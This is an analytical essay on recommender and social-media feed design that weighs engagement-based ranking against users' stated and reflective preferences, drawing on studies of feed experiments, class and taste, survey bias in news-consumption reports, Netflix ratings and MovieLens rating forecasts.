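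In interviews, twenty participants then designed a feed for an invented person, choosing between a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" and a young conservative. They discussed what values should guide that person's feed, then ranked or removed posts from a set of 15. Their feeds put trustworthy sources near the top and resembled a feed ranked by engagement less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also mixed left and right about as much as the engagement feed did, which is evidence against the fear that people would use such control to build echo chambers. One participant called the engagement feed a "war zone", and most participants preferred their own feeds.

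A critic could object that participants never chose NewsGuard's definition of quality. That objection is weaker for news than for entertainment, because accuracy isn't only a matter of taste. Two participants wanted to build trustworthy feeds but didn't know which outlets were reliable, and ended up favouring attention-grabbing posts. A reliability rating would have helped them build the feeds they wanted. The same defence wouldn't apply to a label that ranked documentaries above comedies, unless the user had asked for documentaries.

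Kim and colleagues also excluded four people who showed no gap between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with. They explain that earlier research had already established that such gaps exist, and that they wanted to learn how people understand them. The exclusion can't have created the gap, since 34 of the 38 people who reached that stage showed one. But the researchers counted a gap only when someone engaged with low-quality news after giving it at most one coin. Someone who clicked on science posts out of duty but wanted fewer of them would not have qualified. The interviews therefore provide little evidence about what people without this kind of conflict think.

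A bigger problem is that Kim and colleagues had participants choose posts for an invented person, so that they would not feel judged on their own tastes. People often choose more virtuously for others than for themselves. One participant included a post because it would be good for the invented person to consider what most people think. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method may have moved participants further from how they would think about their own feeds. The results are good evidence of what these young adults think a feed should be like, but weaker evidence of what they want to watch.

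The experiment also gave participants little opportunity to favour entertainment. All the posts concerned news, politics or science, and recruitment excluded people who rarely used social media for news. The interviewers' script suggested values to discuss, including relevance, diversity, trustworthiness and educational value, but not entertainment. Eleven participants then mentioned trustworthiness or accuracy, nine mentioned information or education, and five mentioned entertainment. One participant who saw social media as a source of fun built a feed to keep people on the site, and Kim and colleagues discuss this among four "exceptions". The engagement feed was also a weak comparison, because it ranked posts by their total reactions on Facebook and wasn't tailored to the invented person.

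Kim and colleagues anticipate part of the elitism charge. They warn that giving users sliders for values such as trustworthiness could nudge people towards what designers prefer. They suggest instead letting people describe a good feed in their own words to a language model, which would turn the description into a ranking.

### Rest, company and regret

The boy who called the news posh did watch *Monte Carlo*, a satirical talk show about politics whose two hosts joked about the day's events. He sometimes watched it with friends, and they nearly always talked about it at school the next morning. An evening like that provides rest and company, which viewers couldn't report if they were asked only whether each clip was informative.

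But ranking on reflective preferences doesn't require anyone to disapprove of *Monte Carlo*. If the boy endorses watching it, its endorsement score should be high. The charge succeeds against designers who decide in advance what a reflective person will want, but it is much weaker against those who ask each person and accept the answer.

People from less privileged homes also regret how they use their phones. Jansson and colleagues surveyed 2,401 Swedish adults in 2021 and looked closely at those aged 20 to 35. Among people who said they had grown up in homes without books, music and art, 49% fully agreed that they wasted time on their phones, compared with 39% of those whose homes had plenty. But people from the most affluent homes were more likely to fully agree than those from the least affluent, at 48% compared with 38%. These differences may not mean much because some of the groups were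 small, with only 35 people from homes without books, music and art and 42 from the most affluent homes. The difference between the sexes was clearer, with 49% of young women and 29% of young men fully agreeing.

None of the respondents from homes without books fully agreed that they were good at limiting their phone use, compared with 13% of those from homes with many books. If the difference is real, people with fewer advantages could benefit at least as much as others from help with self-control.

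These results are compatible with Hartley's. A person can regret an hour on her phone without wishing she had spent it reading about foreign affairs. Class may therefore affect what people would rather do with their evenings more than whether they want something different. None of these studies tests this directly, because none compares what people of different classes would want in their feeds on reflection. A platform could test it by showing the same clips to people with different levels of education and comparing how far each group's considered answers depart from its behaviour.

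Designers could avoid promoting a single ideal by learning each person's own, and Stanford (2026) describes a comparison of X's feed with users' stated values. Bourdieu's followers might reply that class also shapes personal ideals. The boy who avoided the news said he sometimes wished he knew more about society, and that following politics makes people "seem clever". If he told a platform he wanted more politics, it might promote upper-class taste to him as if it were his own. However, it would be at least as condescending to assume that a boy of his background couldn't really want to understand politics. Gans's principle that people have a right to the culture they prefer should also protect a preference for a culture they didn't grow up with.

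### Engineers also have tastes

Defenders of engagement ranking sometimes present it as the democratic alternative because it takes people as they are. The anthropologist Nick Seaver, who spent years among the people who build music recommenders, discussed in an interview with CaMP Anthropology (2024) how engineers' theories about culture affect how their algorithms work. Sag (2024), in *Book Review*, draws from Seaver's *Computing Taste* the lesson that people make subjective choices about what data to collect, how to build and test models, and what counts as success.

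Seaver also found snobbery among engineers. In passages Kommers quotes from the book, they arrange listeners in a pyramid, with casual "lean-back" listeners near the bottom. One engineer complained that "it's hard to recommend shitty music to people who want shitty music". But lean-back listeners made up most of the potential market, so companies had good reason to please them. Commercial pressure pushed this engineer to serve a taste he disliked, which is an advantage of judging recommenders by their popularity.

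Popularity still depends on what a company counts. When X reduced the weight of replies, for example, posts that provoke people to write back lost influence. Counting replies also gives more influence to people who like to argue in public. Several participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment suspected that a few very active users shaped everyone's feed. Sgarro and Ramachandran argue that engagement metrics contain their own philosophy, in which whatever people spend time on is best for them, and they call this logic convenient for the companies.

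The complaint about power applies to both kinds of ranking, since companies set the weights in each. The complaint about taste applies more strongly to reflective ranking, because only some people answer surveys, while everyone who uses a platform leaves some record of behaviour. Those who do answer may also say what they think educated people would say.

### Adopting cultural aims in the open

For about a century, public service broadcasters have openly tried to shape what people watch. The BBC, which British households fund mainly through a licence fee, has a mission to inform, educate and entertain. Public service media usually aim to reach the whole population, cover everything from news to comedy, serve minorities as well as majorities, and give people some shared culture.

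A broadcaster with such aims can justify showing opera by arguing that a democracy needs informed citizens and a varied culture, without claiming that each viewer secretly wants to watch it. People who disagree can raise their objections with politicians and regulators. A platform could justify promoting reliable news in a similar way. This would be more honest than saying that users' better selves want it, particularly when the benefit goes to other people, as it does when voters are better informed. But a private company has no public mandate for such aims, and its users can't vote on the value of w.

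Stating an aim openly doesn't stop it from favouring one class. In Hartley's research, young people with more cultural capital praised the Danish public broadcaster, DR, as trustworthy. Some of those with less confused its news programme with another channel's, and one said it was "all the same anyway". However, Danish public broadcasting did reach the boy who avoided posh news, through *Monte Carlo*, a comedy that had started as a radio programme on a public service channel devoted mainly to popular music. Hartley says no survey of his habits would have classed it as news.

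## The view that neither kind of preference should have the last word

Some of the strongest critics of engagement ranking do not want stated preferences to replace it. In 2023, *Human bias in algorithm design*, by Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, called the industry's commitment to revealed preferences "outmoded and indefensible", but said that fully replacing behaviour with stated preferences "is not a solution". Their co-authors included Kleinberg and Raghavan, who had worked with Mullainathan on the model of moreish content, and Sunstein, the advocate of nudges.

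Proponents of this view object to relying on behaviour because it depends on circumstances that algorithms often miss. Workers save more for retirement when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it comes out of their present income. An algorithm with data on only the first choice would infer that people want to save a lot, and one with data on only the second would infer the opposite. Similarly, someone who values economic news may read about celebrities after work because that is all she can handle.

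Their case against relying on stated preferences comes from psychological research on intuitive choices. People know what they chose but often don't know how they came to choose it. For example, someone can say that the nachos look better than the salad without knowing why.

This supports a narrower conclusion than the one Morewedge and colleagues draw. When a platform asks the gossip viewer whether a video was worth her time, she may answer accurately without being able to explain why. Her answer is less reliable if the platform asks her for a rule, such as "less gossip". Perhaps only one presenter's sneering tone bothers her, and she would miss the rest of the gossip. Her record of watching and skipping might reveal that pattern even if she couldn't describe it. Her behaviour would then be useful evidence even if her endorsement had more authority.

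Morewedge and colleagues recommend experiments to find out where behaviour and considered preferences diverge. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* examines this question on Twitter. Morewedge and colleagues also recommend models that combine the two kinds of evidence, but they don't say how much each should count.

### A weighted sum, and who sets the weight

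The simplest mixture is the weighted sum of engagement and endorsement used earlier to choose between the gossip clip and the explainer. A company could run experiments to find the best weight w, but it would first have to decide what counts as best.

If the standard is retention, the company also has to run long tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite one in which Facebook removed some measures of quality, including one that detects clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy", watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. These tests concerned quality scores, but survey answers could have similarly slow effects, and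 a platform that stopped a test early could choose the wrong weight for them even for its own purposes. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a commentary on feed design, most platforms don't run such comparisons for longer than three months.

Alternatively, the company could choose the w that leaves users most satisfied. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that most ranking changes affect satisfaction too little to measure reliably. When Facebook overhauled its feed in 2018 to promote "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by only 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being. Even if the effect were clear, satisfaction is itself something people report when asked, so using it to decide how much their reports should count assumes that reports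 have authority over behaviour. This resembles the regress of higher-order desires, except that here the company ends the regress by choosing a value for w.

The weighted sum softens the elitism charge, because a viewer who keeps watching gossip will push it up her feed even if the designer dislikes it. But the designer still chooses the survey question. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. Surveys can help reduce misinformation. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to the ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

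Even a fixed weight w doesn't give endorsement the same influence everywhere, because that influence also depends on how good the survey predictions are. Several platforms reported that the same survey model can perform differently on topics such as cats and politics.

Companies have adopted this design cautiously. Most of the platforms at the workshop used surveys, but when the Knight-Georgetown Institute looked at a wider range of services in or after 2025, it found the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". Answers are noisy, and frequent questions annoy people. Many companies also tie employees' targets and bonuses to engagement, so staff who argue for a higher w may be arguing against their own interests. The clearest recent example of a survey prediction that directly affects ranking is the model Meta described in 2026 for Facebook's short videos. Pinterest uses surveys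 about qualities such as "inspiration" to evaluate new models before launch. Users' answers then test the whole formula instead of being a term in it, and Pinterest has to decide what result is good enough.

### Treating behaviour as evidence of value

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to avoid setting weights by hand. They assumed that a recommendation either has value for a user or doesn't, and that nobody can observe which. Clicks, replies and other actions count only as evidence of this hidden value. To interpret them, the researchers needed an "anchor", an action whose meaning they were willing to assume. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button, and assumed that nobody who valued a notification would press it.

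A simplified example with invented numbers shows how people's use of one button can help interpret their other actions. Suppose that among people who click on a notification but don't value it, 2% press "See less often".

- Of 10,000 people who clicked, 70 pressed the button. If they are 2% of the people who didn't value the notification, there were 3,500 such people, so 65% of those who clicked did value it.
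- Of 10,000 people who clicked and then replied, 14 pressed the button. That implies 700 people who didn't value the notification, so 93% did.

Milli and colleagues obtained similar figures from three days of real notifications. They began by assuming a 50% chance that a notification had value. A click raised this to 65%, watching a video to 77% and a reply to 93%.

However, nobody can observe the 2%. Milli and colleagues derived the equivalent figures partly by assuming that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by an algorithm did. They warn that this method is rough, since an algorithm that aims for clicks may get more of them without providing more value. They also revised the model when its results seemed implausible. In one version, a click lowered the probability of value to 32%, because people often click on a notification before deciding they want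 fewer like it. Once the model allowed for this, a click became evidence of value. The correction is sensible, but it means the model fits the researchers' expectations partly because they adjusted it to do so. They suggest checking its scores against what users say they value, but they did not do this.

The most important decision in this design is the choice of anchor. A button is less open to the charge of elitism than a label such as "quality", because users press it themselves. But pressing it is also a momentary act, and the model does not account for whether the person endorses having pressed it. The regress stops at the button press only because the designers chose to stop it there.

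"See less often" also detects annoyance better than guilt. The gossip viewer may never press it, and the model would then treat her eager clicks as evidence that she values gossip. Some groups may also press the button more readily than others when equally displeased, and a model that assumes a single rate would overestimate their displeasure.

Such feedback is scarce but useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. When Facebook used signals such as closing a post to predict what people would dislike, its "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3%.

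### Inferring value from return visits

Four researchers at Meta looked for value in whether people come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, adapted the model by Kleinberg and colleagues in which system 2 looks ahead and system 1 reacts. They assume that each session makes further visits more likely in two ways. Moreish content creates an urge to return that fades quickly, while useful content gives a reason to return that fades slowly. For a single past session, the increase in the user's rate of visiting after time s is:

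increase = α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)

α₁ depends on how moreish the session was and α₂ on how useful it was, while β₁ and β₂ set how fast the two effects fade. The user's rate of visiting is a constant base rate plus the increases from all her past sessions. In most of the simulations β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the urge had fallen to about 2% of its original strength and the effect of usefulness to about 37%.

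Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if people behave as the model assumes, a platform with enough data can separate the two effects by their timing and then rank items by usefulness alone. In simulations, this achieved the highest possible utility, while ranking by both usefulness and moreishness achieved roughly half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. But the simulated users followed the model's rules, so the results don't show that real people behave this way.

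The design has the advantages that nobody has to answer a survey and that a viewer who keeps returning because gossip cheers her up counts as well served, whatever designers think of gossip. But it depends on impulses fading faster than reasons. When Agarwal and colleagues made both effects fade at the same speed, they could no longer reliably tell moreish content from useful content. They also left out long-term addiction, which is a serious gap because the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested that habits can last for weeks.

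People may also stop using a service because it worked. Hinge describes itself as the dating app "designed to be deleted", since someone who finds a lasting relationship no longer needs it. Hinge asks users how their dates went, which return visits alone would not show.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a platform trying to maximise users' total utility over time might do best by alternating useful sessions with moreish ones, because the moreish ones would bring people back. The gossip viewer could reasonably object to a platform luring her back for her own good.

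### Asking in context and in conversation

Some conflicts between preferences may disappear if a platform knows what a person is using it for. *Tasteply* (Choi and Lee, 2026) describes an experimental feed for the social network Bluesky. The system sorts posts a user has liked into groups, which she can rearrange to match her purposes, such as relaxing or doing research. Each group becomes a point on a map, and the feed gives more weight to the groups nearest her cursor. A slider controls how much her general taste counts. The gossip viewer could have one point for unwinding and another for learning, and neither would have to be her true preference.

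Five researchers in human–computer interaction each explored the system for 15 minutes. One recalled that on ordinary feeds, a niche interest they had looked at briefly kept reappearing in unrelated sessions. Another suggested that a like should affect only the purposes active at the time. But a participant with a specific goal could barely tell nearby positions on the map apart and preferred to choose a single group. The study is too small and specialised to show whether most people would use such a map. The map also leaves the conflict between reflective and momentary preferences unresolved, because the feed follows the cursor even when someone who planned an evening of learning moves it to unwinding.

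Conversation could help people who haven't yet formed a preference. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI shopping agents ask too many questions and explain too little. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time may not know that tread depth affects where she can walk safely, so she can't say what depth she wants. She can say immediately what price she wants to pay, but she may need examples or an explanation before she can judge other features.

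The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and every participant wanted examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Participants could then state a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues also tested five AI models on simulated shoppers. The shoppers had up to five turns of conversation in which to learn enough to recognise the right product. No model succeeded more than 56% of the time in any product category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.3% when it received the shopper's full preferences at the start, but 27.6% when it had to help the shopper develop them. More capable models have appeared since, but a better score would not fix a problem with the test. Each simulated shopper has a target product from the beginning, and the agent succeeds if the shopper ends up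 with it. Saracay and colleagues speak of constructing preferences, but their test relies on hidden preferences of the kind that Infante and colleagues doubt exist, so it can't detect an agent that talks people into wanting something.

That matters more for feeds than for boots, because an agent that explains tread depth gives a shopper a fact she can use for her own purposes, while one that explains why she should spend her evening on a documentary is promoting a taste. People may also decline to take part. Participants at the workshop summarised by Cunningham and colleagues thought an AI assistant could give users more control, but that it would be difficult to get people to write whole sentences when so few use simpler controls.

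### Executives who cannot agree on a metric

*So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) presents the disagreement as a short play. The executives of Gamaface, a fictional company whose technology guides three billion people through their days, meet to choose a metric for whether the company gives users what they really want. The table applies the metrics they propose to an evening the gossip viewer spends watching gossip.

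| Executive | Proposed metric | Result for the evening |
|---|---|---|
| Randy, a libertarian | Engagement, with occasional checks on whether users are doing what they most want to do at that moment | Good, if she says yes while watching |
| Harald, a user researcher | How much users regret their activities when they look back carefully | Bad, if she regrets it on Sunday |
| Nichola, an ethicist | What similar users with more experience of life engage with and don't regret | Depends on what older viewers came to think |
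| Nichola's alternative | How well users' lives match the advice of a philosophy, religion or expert they choose | Depends on which guide she chooses |

Randy finds it disrespectful to override people's present desires for the sake of an inferred ideal. Harald points out that people often regret what they wanted at the time. Nichola doubts that regret is a good guide, because someone who regrets one course of action might have regretted the alternative even more.

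More data would not settle the argument, because the executives would need a standard of success to test which metric works best, and each metric is a proposal for that standard. If Harald's system made people regret less but engage less, he would call it a success and Randy would call it a failure. Real designs have the same problem, since counting return visits can't show that they are the right measure of value.

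Lyngs and colleagues consider clicks or time spent, used alone, clearly worse than the alternatives, and they propose letting users choose how a system infers their preferences. This proposal answers the elitism charge well, because the person affected would make the choice. But the company would still set the default. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues quote, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on their posts when they had to turn the setting on, whereas 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

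### The burden of steering a feed

Users who have no such choice can still try to influence a feed by refusing what it offers. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates when this is worthwhile. In Shirali's model, the platform maximises engagement, while the user's system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 determines for how long.

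Suppose gossip holds everyone's attention longer than explainers do, and enough other users prefer gossip for the platform to show it by default. The gossip viewer gets value a from gossip and a higher value b from explainers. If she refuses gossip, the platform will learn to show her explainers, but she gets nothing at the step when she refuses. She also discounts the future by a factor of γ per step, where γ is less than 1.

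- If she accepts gossip at every step, her total value is a/(1 − γ).
- If she refuses once and gets explainers from then on, it is γb/(1 − γ).

Refusing is better only if γb is greater than a. Shirali expresses this in terms of the user's horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead she takes into account:

horizon > b/(b − a)

If explainers are worth 5 to her and gossip is worth 1, she needs a horizon of only 1.25 steps. If gossip is worth 4, she needs 5 steps, and if it is worth 4.5, she needs 10. The hardest content to steer away from is therefore content she likes almost as much as the alternative. If her horizon is too short, she accepts gossip every time and the platform has no reason to change.

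A button for showing disinterest can reduce this burden, even if pressing it takes a little effort. It lets the viewer tell the platform what she wants while still watching some gossip. With a small cost c for pressing the button, the condition becomes:

horizon > (b − ka + c)/(b − a)

Here k is the time an explainer holds her attention divided by the time gossip does. When b is 5, a is 4 and c is 0.1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.1 if gossip holds her attention twice as long as an explainer. It falls only to 4.7 if gossip holds her attention ten times as long, so the button helps least with the most absorbing content.

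Shirali assumes that users know how much they value each kind of content and that the platform understands their strategies. Real users may know less, which could make steering harder than the formula implies. They may also have to steer repeatedly. In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but at other times wants a favourite singer whose songs are too distracting for work. This listener would have to reject the singer's songs again in the next working session, whereas a control like Tasteply's map would let them make the change with one movement of the cursor.

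## Whether survey answers report wants or self-image

Most alternatives to engagement ranking depend at some point on people saying what they want. When a viewer who watches gossip videos says in a survey that she would like an explainer about interest rates in her feed, she may want it, or she may like to think of herself as someone who wants it. Opponents of reflective ranking suspect that the second is common, and that a platform relying on surveys would therefore serve people's self-image instead of their wants.

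### Flattery, hope and forgetting

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that others would approve of. The viewer would show it if she praised the explainer because a researcher was listening. Aspiration bias is the tendency to answer as the person one hopes to be, even when nobody else will see the answer. Answers about past behaviour can also be wrong because people forget what they did. If a survey asks the viewer how many explainers she watched last week, she may have to guess.

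All of these can produce the same exaggerated answer, but they respond differently when a researcher changes how the question is put.

| Source of the error | What the researcher does | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Social desirability bias | Hides each person's answer, with an anonymous form or a list experiment | The exaggeration shrinks |
| Aspiration bias | Hides the answer and also compares it with a log of behaviour | The exaggeration remains, and is largest among people who most admire the activity |
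| Forgetting | Asks at the time or soon afterwards | Errors shrink, whether they were too high or too low |

A list experiment lets people report a sensitive activity without admitting to it. The researcher reads a list of harmless activities to one random group, and the same list with the sensitive activity added to another. People say only how many of the activities they did. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share of people who did the sensitive one.

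Logs can reliably check what people say they did, but not what they say they want. If a viewer claims to have watched five explainers and the log shows one, her claim is false. If she says she wants explainers and the log shows gossip, she may be flattering herself or sincerely unhappy with her habits. Exaggerated reports of behaviour therefore support the objection only indirectly, by showing how much self-image can affect answers that can be checked against logs.

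### The missing television audience

The clearest example is television news. Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, compared Americans' answers to a large election survey in 2000 with audience records from Nielsen, a company that had attached meters to the television sets in about 5,000 homes. Respondents were asked how many days in the past week they had watched the national network news. Their answers implied a nightly audience of 85 to 110 million people, while the meter records implied 30 to 35 million. People exaggerated about threefold on average, but about twofold among those aged 55 and over and more than eightfold among those aged 18 to 34.

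Social desirability is an obvious possible reason for people to exaggerate how much news they watch, since good citizens are supposed to follow it. In *Improving Media Effects Research through Better Measurement of News Exposure*, Prior tested this with a telephone survey of 916 people and found no sign of it. When interviewers asked directly, 66% of people said they had watched a news programme the day before. In a list experiment, other people said only how many activities on a list they had done, not which ones. Those who heard four activities, such as taking a shower, reported doing 2.55 on average. Those whose list also included watching the news reported 3.26. The difference implies that 71% had watched, so hiding the answers did not lower the figure. With about 300 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of several percentage points, but not one large enough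 to explain a threefold exaggeration.

Carelessness didn't explain it either. Prior asked some people to think for at least 15 seconds before answering, and they reported watching television news 4.9 days a week, compared with 4.7 for people without that instruction. He concluded that people cannot recall separate evenings of ordinary viewing, so they infer a number from what they know about themselves. Someone interested in politics assumes that she must watch the news more often than she can remember.

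If this explanation is right, people are not lying, but their self-image still affects their answers, because they estimate what they did from a belief about what sort of person they are. A list experiment would not detect this, because someone who sincerely believes that she watched the news will count it whether or not anyone can identify her answer.

Barthel, Mitchell and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring News Consumption in a Digital Era*, found a pattern that looks more like aspiration bias. They compared 1,694 American adults' survey answers with records from tracking software on their phones and computers. The survey was online, so respondents had no interviewer to impress. Yet those who called following the news "very important" to being a good citizen were more likely than others to overestimate how much news they got. Barthel and colleagues suggest that such people may report how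 often they intend to follow the news. Prior's explanation also fits, since people who value the news may assume that they follow it. Part of the difference between the survey and the logs comes from reading the software missed rather than from exaggeration, because most participants had other devices without the software, and it generally couldn't record news read inside apps.

Forgetting can produce errors in both directions. Shalev, Naab and Tsfati (2025), in *Self-Reporting News Use in Situ and in Retrospect*, asked 1,414 people in Israel to report their news viewing repeatedly over four days, then to recall the same period on the fifth day. In retrospect, people underreported television news and overreported news on social media. A wish to seem well informed would hardly make people leave out television news. But both sets of answers were self-reports, so comparing them cannot measure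 any self-flattery common to both.

Even when survey answers are clearly too high, respondents may not be trying to look good. *Measuring reading time* compared questionnaire answers about children's reading with logs that families kept using a stopwatch. The questionnaire answers were too high, possibly because of social desirability, but parents may also have counted the same session twice, once as shared reading and once as homework.

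Lists of interests are closer to the data a recommender would use. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests that 698 users of a news recommender had put in their profiles with the articles they clicked. For 77% of them, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. On average, though, that category had only about 14% of the weight in a profile, and the three most-clicked categories together had about 26%. The study attributes the difference to people's broad reading and changing circumstances, rather than to inaccurate profiles. Clicks alone can't confirm this explanation, because someone who lists science and clicks on sport could be exaggerating her interest in science or could just be tired.

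### Five stars for a documentary

People who distrust stated preferences often cite Netflix. At a briefing reported by Variety in March 2017, Todd Yellin, the company's vice-president of product, said that users would give documentaries five stars and silly films three, but still watch the silly films more often. Netflix had once relied entirely on star ratings to personalise its recommendations, and at one point had over 10 billion of them. It later gave them less weight because, Yellin said, "the implicit signal of your behavior is more important". In 2017 it replaced the stars with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down.

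A star rating may be a judgment of a film's quality rather than a report of how often the user wants to watch films like it. This could explain why Netflix users seem to have claimed to want documentaries that they didn't really want. Someone can give a superb documentary about a famine five stars and want to see something like it twice a year. She can also think a comedy is mediocre and want one like it every Friday. Both ratings are honest and consistent with what she watches, and the mistake would be to interpret a high rating as a request for more films of that kind.

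Netflix's own explanation in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* supports this interpretation. Many members were confused about what the stars did, because on shopping and review sites a rating contributes to a public average. Members who thought they were reviewing films for other people had reason to judge quality, and perhaps to look discerning. Netflix defined a thumbs-up more narrowly, to mean that a member likes a title and wants similar suggestions. In tests, thumbs received 200% more ratings than stars. Such a large increase suggests that people found the new question clearer or easier, but it doesn't show whether their answers were more truthful.

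Yellin also gave no figures, so we don't know how large the difference was or how many members showed it. It could arise partly because the ratings and the viewing came from different people, if documentary lovers rate generously and watch little.

The gossip viewer's two-star rating of the clip is just as ambiguous. She might be asking for fewer clips like it in her feed, or she might only mean that it was badly made or that she is embarrassed to have watched it.

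### How much inflation changes a ranking

In the earlier example, the explainer overtakes the gossip clip once the weight w on endorsement reaches about 0.29. Suppose the viewer's self-image inflated the explainer's endorsement from an accurate 0.35 to 0.60. With the accurate figure and its engagement score of 0.40, the explainer's combined score would be 0.40 − 0.05w. The clip's score is still 0.52 − 0.22w. Setting the two equal gives 0.17w = 0.12, so the explainer would not overtake the clip until w reached about 0.71. At any weight between 0.29 and 0.71, the explainer ranks first only because of the inflation.

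If she inflates both answers by 0.25, nothing changes. The general formula for the point at which the explainer overtakes the clip is:

w = E/(E + D)

The clip leads in engagement by E = 0.12, and the explainer leads in endorsement by D. If survey answers overstate endorsement of both by the same amount, D doesn't change, so only uneven bias distorts the ranking.

| What her answers do | Accurate endorsement of explainer | Accurate endorsement of clip | w at which the explainer should win |
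|---|---|---|---|
| Report both accurately | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Inflate both by 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| Inflate only the explainer, by 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Inflate the explainer by 0.25 and understate the clip by 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 | None up to 1 |

The last case is plausible, because someone who overstates her interest in economics may also understate her interest in gossip. She then wants the clip more than the explainer by either measure, but the recommender wrongly shows her the explainer at every weight above 0.29.

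Inflating every survey score by the same amount is harmless here because ranking by a weighted sum depends only on the differences between scores. It could matter under the rule that Meta's researchers published, which penalises videos with a predicted survey score below 0.38. That rule would penalise an explainer with an accurate score of 0.35, but not if inflation raised the score to 0.60.

We therefore need to know whether people exaggerate more about some topics than others. Prior's figures can't show this because they all concern news. They also vary between groups of people, which is a problem for a platform that trains one model on everybody's answers. He mentions a 1989 experiment that suggests some errors occur across topics. People asked about a "typical week" reported more news viewing than people asked about the past week, but they also reported more evening entertainment, which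 few people would overstate for prestige.

### Guessing one's own rating

A platform can avoid some of these difficulties by asking people for a forecast they can check later. MovieLens is a non-commercial film recommender run by a research group at the University of Minnesota. From March 2023 to May 2024, its homepage showed members a film's title and asked whether they had seen it. Those who said no could predict their rating, from half a star to five stars, and say how sure they were. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, compared these predictions with the members' later ratings.

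Members made 26,020 guesses. Chen and colleagues could use 551 of them, from 277 members who later rated the film, typically about two months after guessing. The researchers left out ratings that members entered within a day of guessing, because most of these came within half an hour, too soon for anyone to have watched the film. They compared the guesses with MovieLens's own predictions and with those of recommenders that they trained on up to 33 million ratings. The trained recommenders also used all the ratings the member had made up to the moment of the guess.

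| Forecast | Correlation with later rating | Average error, in stars | Pairs of films in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member's guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| Trained recommenders | 0.54 to 0.59 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 64% to 67% |
| MovieLens | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |

Members barely exaggerated how much they would like a film. On average, they rated it 0.02 stars lower than they had guessed they would, whereas MovieLens's predictions were 0.51 stars too high. Adding members' guesses to all the information the trained recommenders used reduced the mean squared error of the forecast by 26%.

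Earlier psychology research gave reason to expect the opposite. In one well-known experiment, people predicted their reaction to an event better from a stranger's report of it than from information about the event itself. Chen and colleagues think the MovieLens members did well because they knew things that ratings don't record, such as what they had thought of a trailer or what a friend had told them. Their advantage was larger for films that few people had rated.

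In ranking one member's films, which is what a feed has to do, the difference between members' guesses and the trained recommenders was too small to be statistically clear. The recommenders also did at least as well as the guesses on 238 films that members had rated long before, typically about four years earlier, but now said they had not seen. These are mostly old, popular films, about which a recommender has plenty of data. Although members had forgotten seeing them, their guesses correlated at 0.67 with their old ratings, which the guesses could not have influenced.

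Predicting a rating leaves less room for self-flattery than stating an ideal. The question is about one film, so a member's general picture of herself as a lover of documentaries has less influence on her answer. It asks what she will think of the film, not what sort of viewer she would like to be. Her prediction can also be checked against her later rating. If the gossip viewer predicts that she will give a lecture four and a half stars and then gives it two, she and the platform can both see the mistake, whereas nothing she does next month can disprove her statement that ideally she would watch only lectures.

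But the MovieLens members were predicting a rating, which is also a self-report. A member who gives documentaries five stars because she admires them could predict those ratings perfectly and still prefer to watch comedies in the evening, as in Yellin's story. An average error close to zero could also hide predictions that were too high for documentaries and too low for comedies, and that uneven bias would distort a ranking.

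Members also decided which films to watch and rate. They later rated about 10% of the unseen films for which they had guessed five stars, but only 0.6% of those for which they had guessed one star. When Chen and colleagues reweighted the results to represent the unrated films better, the guesses still predicted ratings more accurately, with a correlation of 0.75 against 0.54 for the better of the two trained recommenders. Reweighting can't correct for reasons for watching or rating a film that the data don't record. Still, anyone who thinks people's answers mostly reflect self-image has to explain why a single guess predicted a member's rating so much better than recommenders trained on 33 million ratings.

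### Wordings that reduce the bias

Urging people to think harder does little, as Prior's 15-second test suggests, but giving them a point of comparison helps. In his telephone survey, people who heard the ordinary question reported watching network news 2.6 days a week. Reports were 0.6 days lower when the interviewer said, before asking, that only one American in ten watched it on a typical weekday evening. They were 0.5 days lower when the interviewer said that few Americans watched and 0.4 days lower when the interviewer said that many did. If people were overreporting to look good, hearing that many others watched should have raised their answers. The lower answers are therefore evidence against social desirability as the explanation. Prior thinks the comparison with others helped people estimate more realistically. The largest reductions came from college graduates who followed politics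 closely.

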